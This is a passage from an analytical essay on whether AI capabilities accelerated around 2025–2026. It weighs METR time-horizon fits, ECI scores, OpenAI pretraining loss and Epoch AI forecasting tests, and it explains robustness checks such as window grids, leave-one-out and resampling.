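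Including unreleased models makes METR's picture more current, but these models are near the end of the series, where they can shift the fitted trend most, so how they are dated matters. If older models are dated by their release and the newest by internal dates two months earlier, a year of progress appears to take ten months and the new pace looks 20% faster. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for why the ratio is lower with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Scores that were too low just before October 2025 would flatten the old trend and steepen the new one.

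METR had reasons besides the fitted line. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

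*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong replotted METR's published points for different groups of models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a steeper slope fit the points well. Without the smaller Sonnet models, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. When the Mythos models were also left out, the remaining models, mainly Opus, had a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those two lines would soon cross, so dprkay suspected that Opus was temporarily catching up by learning from Mythos. These fits use few points and have wide error bars, but they make a speed-up of about 1.6 as plausible as METR's 1.9.

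*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that dates from 2024, accepts the doubling but questions its cause. It argues that each company sped up once, by about two times, at different dates. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 put it in the lead, so the industry's trend became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025. If the industry had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it is not. On this view, Anthropic's break could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, appearing a year later than it did at OpenAI.

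Public ECI scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, but it would be 1.4 times the first if the period ended six weeks later with Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly lower. Over the same months, the industry's best score stayed on its trend of 14 points a year.

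This evidence supports nostalgebraist on the timing, but it can't settle the cause, since late adoption of reinforcement learning and help from AI could each double the slope. Late adoption of a technique should produce one bend and then a straight line, while AI assistance that improves with each model should make the line bend upwards again. A single bend would not justify what Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls a naive extrapolation, which reaches full recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building better AI systems, in perhaps less than a year.

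### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a hinge, which is two straight lines that meet at a break, to all of these models except one internal model. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

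The new slope covers at most nine months, while the old one covers more than three years. The change is still large, since nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The multiple of 7.1 is much less certain, because the old slope is close to zero and small changes to it affect the ratio a lot. With the same new slope, an old slope of 0.016 would give a ratio of 10, and one of 0.039 would give a ratio of 4. METR's range across different fits is about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

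Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may come from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so the sizes of the falls can't be compared.

A trend can be flat before a break because improvements are accumulating but have not yet been put to use. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements and its unused computing power in several larger training runs over the next five or six months. gw does not claim to be certain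 of this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

If gw is right, the steep section is a jump spread over several models, which would show up as a change in slope in a hinge fit. OpenAI's underlying pace would then lie between the old slope and the new one, and the average fall in loss over the whole period, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, would be a better estimate of it than either. The curve should also flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the faster pace instead comes from a lasting improvement in research, the loss should keep falling at close to 0.156 a year. Nine months of data are too few to tell which explanation is right.

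Other measures show no matching break. Between early February and early July 2026, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 5.5 points, or about 13 a year, which is no faster than the industry's trend since 2024. METR's own capability index, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, shows no break then either. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a METR research note of 5 December, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. Models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and both indices allow long answers. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and the shares of OpenAI's progress that came from this skill and from lower loss have varied over time.

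The 2024 acceleration fits this explanation, with the mismatch reversed. ECI growth nearly doubled while OpenAI's loss was falling slowly, and Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities with almost no change in loss. So the lack of a break in the ECI in 2026 is only weak evidence against a real change in pretraining, and the break in the loss is only weak evidence that AI capabilities as a whole sped up sevenfold.

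## Reporting a trend across many windows

Analysts have to choose dates and models to fit a trend, but they can show how much the result depends on those choices. As a first safeguard, they can set the fitting window, the inclusion rule and the main test before looking at any slopes. This prevents the mistake behind the supposed pause in global warming, where people chose a start date because warming looked slow from there. The initial choices don't have to be perfect, because analysts can also report the results of other reasonable choices.

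Kwa and colleagues wrote the 66 short tasks for measuring older models before any AI had attempted them, so they could not adjust the tasks to suit a trend. But they decided to start their window in 2019 only after fits to shorter periods had given unstable results.

### A grid of start and end dates

After the main fit, the analyst repeats it with several start dates and several end dates. Varying only the start date, as METR did in January, cannot distinguish a real speed-up from an unusually high result for the last model. The table shows why, giving fitted doubling times in months for two invented series, each with nine models released six months apart. In series A, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 at t = 2 years. In series B, it stays at 6 months, but the last model, at t = 4 years, is one doubling above the trend.

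| Window starts at | A, ends at 3 years | A, ends at 3.5 | A, ends at 4 | B, ends at 3 years | B, ends at 3.5 | B, ends at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 year | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

When the window ends at 4 years, both series seem to speed up as the start moves later. If the window ends half a year earlier, only series A shows this pattern.

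METR's recent pace passes this test. The fit to models from 2024 on barely changed when METR added nine months of newer models, so the fast pace did not depend on the last model included.

### Leaving out models

Leaving out each model in turn shows whether the slope depends largely on one model. In series B, the fit to all nine points gives a doubling time of 5.6 months. Dropping any of the first eight models gives 5.5 or 5.6 months, while dropping the last gives 6.0.

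Dropping one model at a time can miss an error that two neighbouring models share. If the last two models in series B were both one doubling too high, the doubling time would be 5.4 months, and dropping either one would raise it only to 5.5. Dropping both would restore it to 6.0. The analyst should also recalculate the trend without the newest two or three models. In series A, where the speed-up is real, dropping the last two lengthens the doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.7. A change like this means the result depends on the recent models, whose values may still be correct.

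The time-horizon estimates for the newest models METR has tested do tend to share errors. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. It also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7, or about three-quarters of a doubling. This drop came almost entirely from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

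Repeating the fit with different sets of models shows whether a trend holds for only one selection. For Anthropic's capabilities index, Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump at Mythos. But adding models to the fit requires measurements of them. METR did not re-measure some older models on its revised tasks because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. This left fewer models for checking whether the trend depends on which ones are included.

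### Resampling the data and the break date

Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast of when AI would reach a time horizon of one month of human work. For each source of error, they applied 10,000 random perturbations to the data and recalculated the date each time. They resampled the tasks, the models and their attempts, multiplied the task lengths by random factors, and changed the settings of the fit. With these sources of error combined, 80% of the forecast dates fell between late 2028 and early 2031.

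Changing the window had a larger effect. With only the models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, before that interval begins. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in this version, which used six models. They also showed that an error in the slope shifts the forecast more than a similar error in the latest measurement. Starting from OpenAI's o1, a doubling time twice as long would delay the forecast date by 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years.

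An analyst who claims a break should search for its date again in each resample, because holding the date fixed would understate the uncertainty in the slopes on either side. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for a benchmark of skill at designing AI experiments. It compared how much computing time models and human experts needed to reach the same score. Relative to the experts, the efficiency of frontier models doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0). The intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence of a faster pace on these tasks. But the resampling redrew only the eight tasks and the runs within them, so the intervals do not include uncertainty from the choice of models.

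The choice of measure mattered even more. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, ignoring computing time, they found no significant break (p = 0.12) and a doubling time of 14.6 months for the whole period. Models had become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the quality of their best results was not improving any faster than before.

### Epoch AI's forecasting test

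A curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the analyst should also test it on later data. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI combined such a test with changes to the measure, the rule for including models, and the curve.

It used four measures of AI ability. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and question difficulty together. It gives model i a chance of answering question j correctly of

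P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI built the fourth measure in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without external tools.

Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, which stayed flat between records. The fourth drew straight lines between consecutive records, so that more frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress.

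It then fitted eight curves to each version. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change |
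| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI used an expanding-window test to compare the curves' forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores and measured the errors, then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods, but chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

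Epoch AI used a leave-one-out test to check whether the ranking of curves was stable. It removed each model in turn, or each continuous tenth of the data in the daily versions, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer models, a curve needs to beat the winner only once to qualify, so the set is deliberately inclusive.

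The ECI, time horizons and mathematics all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 on. Across the three, the reasoning split predicted best. It gives reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope about two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a straight line predicted it best. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But for each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

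The reasoning split did well partly because of hindsight. No reasoning model existed in June 2024, when the ECI test begins, so a forecaster at that date could not have drawn the split. Using it to predict a later score also requires knowing which type of model will be released. Other accelerating curves did well without that information, so the evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for this particular curve.

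The disagreement with WeirdML also limits how widely the result applies. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggested that WeirdML's limits on attempts and tools might explain the difference, because recent training has not focused on those conditions.

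METR's November update included work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend can therefore be stable across every window and still describe only tasks with clear answers.

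### Errors in the human task times

A trend in time horizons also depends on how long METR thinks each task takes a person. Changing those times, unlike changing the window, keeps the dates and models the same. ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with few successful attempts and tasks whose times were only estimates, and it changed METR's doubling time by less than 10%. The individual time horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

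Unlike an error that shifts every horizon equally, an error that grows with task length would change the slope, because only the newest models succeed at the longest tasks. If METR's times for those tasks alone were twice the correct length, the newest horizons would be up to one doubling too high, much as in series B.

METR has few human measurements with which to rule this out. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR could not obtain valid human times. A statistician who works with METR wrote in an online comment that only about 5 of the longest 30 tasks had measured human times. In its January note on limitations, METR acknowledged that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more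 skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would create a related bias, and asked METR for the data.

### Limits of robustness checks

Fits to overlapping windows share data, so a grid of nine similar doubling times is much weaker evidence than nine independent estimates would be. In the nine-point series, the slope from the last seven points has a correlation of 0.68 with the slope from all nine, even if every model's error is independent. This correlation is the square root of 7/15, the ratio of the two windows' values of Σ(t − t̄)².

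An analyst can also make a trend look stable by filling the grid with windows that contain nearly the same models. METR's data has no record-setting models between May 2020 and March 2022, so windows starting in January 2021 and January 2022 contain the same record-setting models. Spacing the start dates by number of models, instead of by calendar year, avoids this repetition.

Even a slope that is stable in every past window doesn't determine future growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results and found that they fit about equally well. A straight line, which means steady exponential growth in the time horizon, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months and reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. A quadratic curve reached them in November 2027 and December 2029. A power law gave dates in between,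 while the fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reached one month. The scores used to compare the curves come from leaving out individual results within the existing data, so they are weak evidence of which curve will predict best beyond it.

Later measurements can rule out some curves. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's record-setting models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was plausible, but said that continued exponential growth was too and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast.

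The sigmoid had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential curve, but this comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. With errors measured in minutes, an estimate that is double the actual horizon adds 16 to the sum of squares for a 4-minute horizon and 14,400 for a 2-hour one. The newest models therefore determine almost the whole fit, as they would in a very short window.

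The simple sigmoid soon failed because new models exceeded its ceiling. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here was June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 49 minutes that November. Steady growth between the two would put the June horizon at about 1.8 hours, and so the ceiling at a little under 4 hours. Opus 4.5 was already above that, although its wide error bar extended below it. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling, and so was its result of just over 7 hours on private tasks alone.

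Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model that is harder to reject. It multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by another for reasoning, so a new technology can keep overall growth fast while an older one levels off. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is evidence against an early plateau, but five months after the predicted inflection point is a short time to detect a gradual slowdown, and METR measures the longest tasks least reliably.
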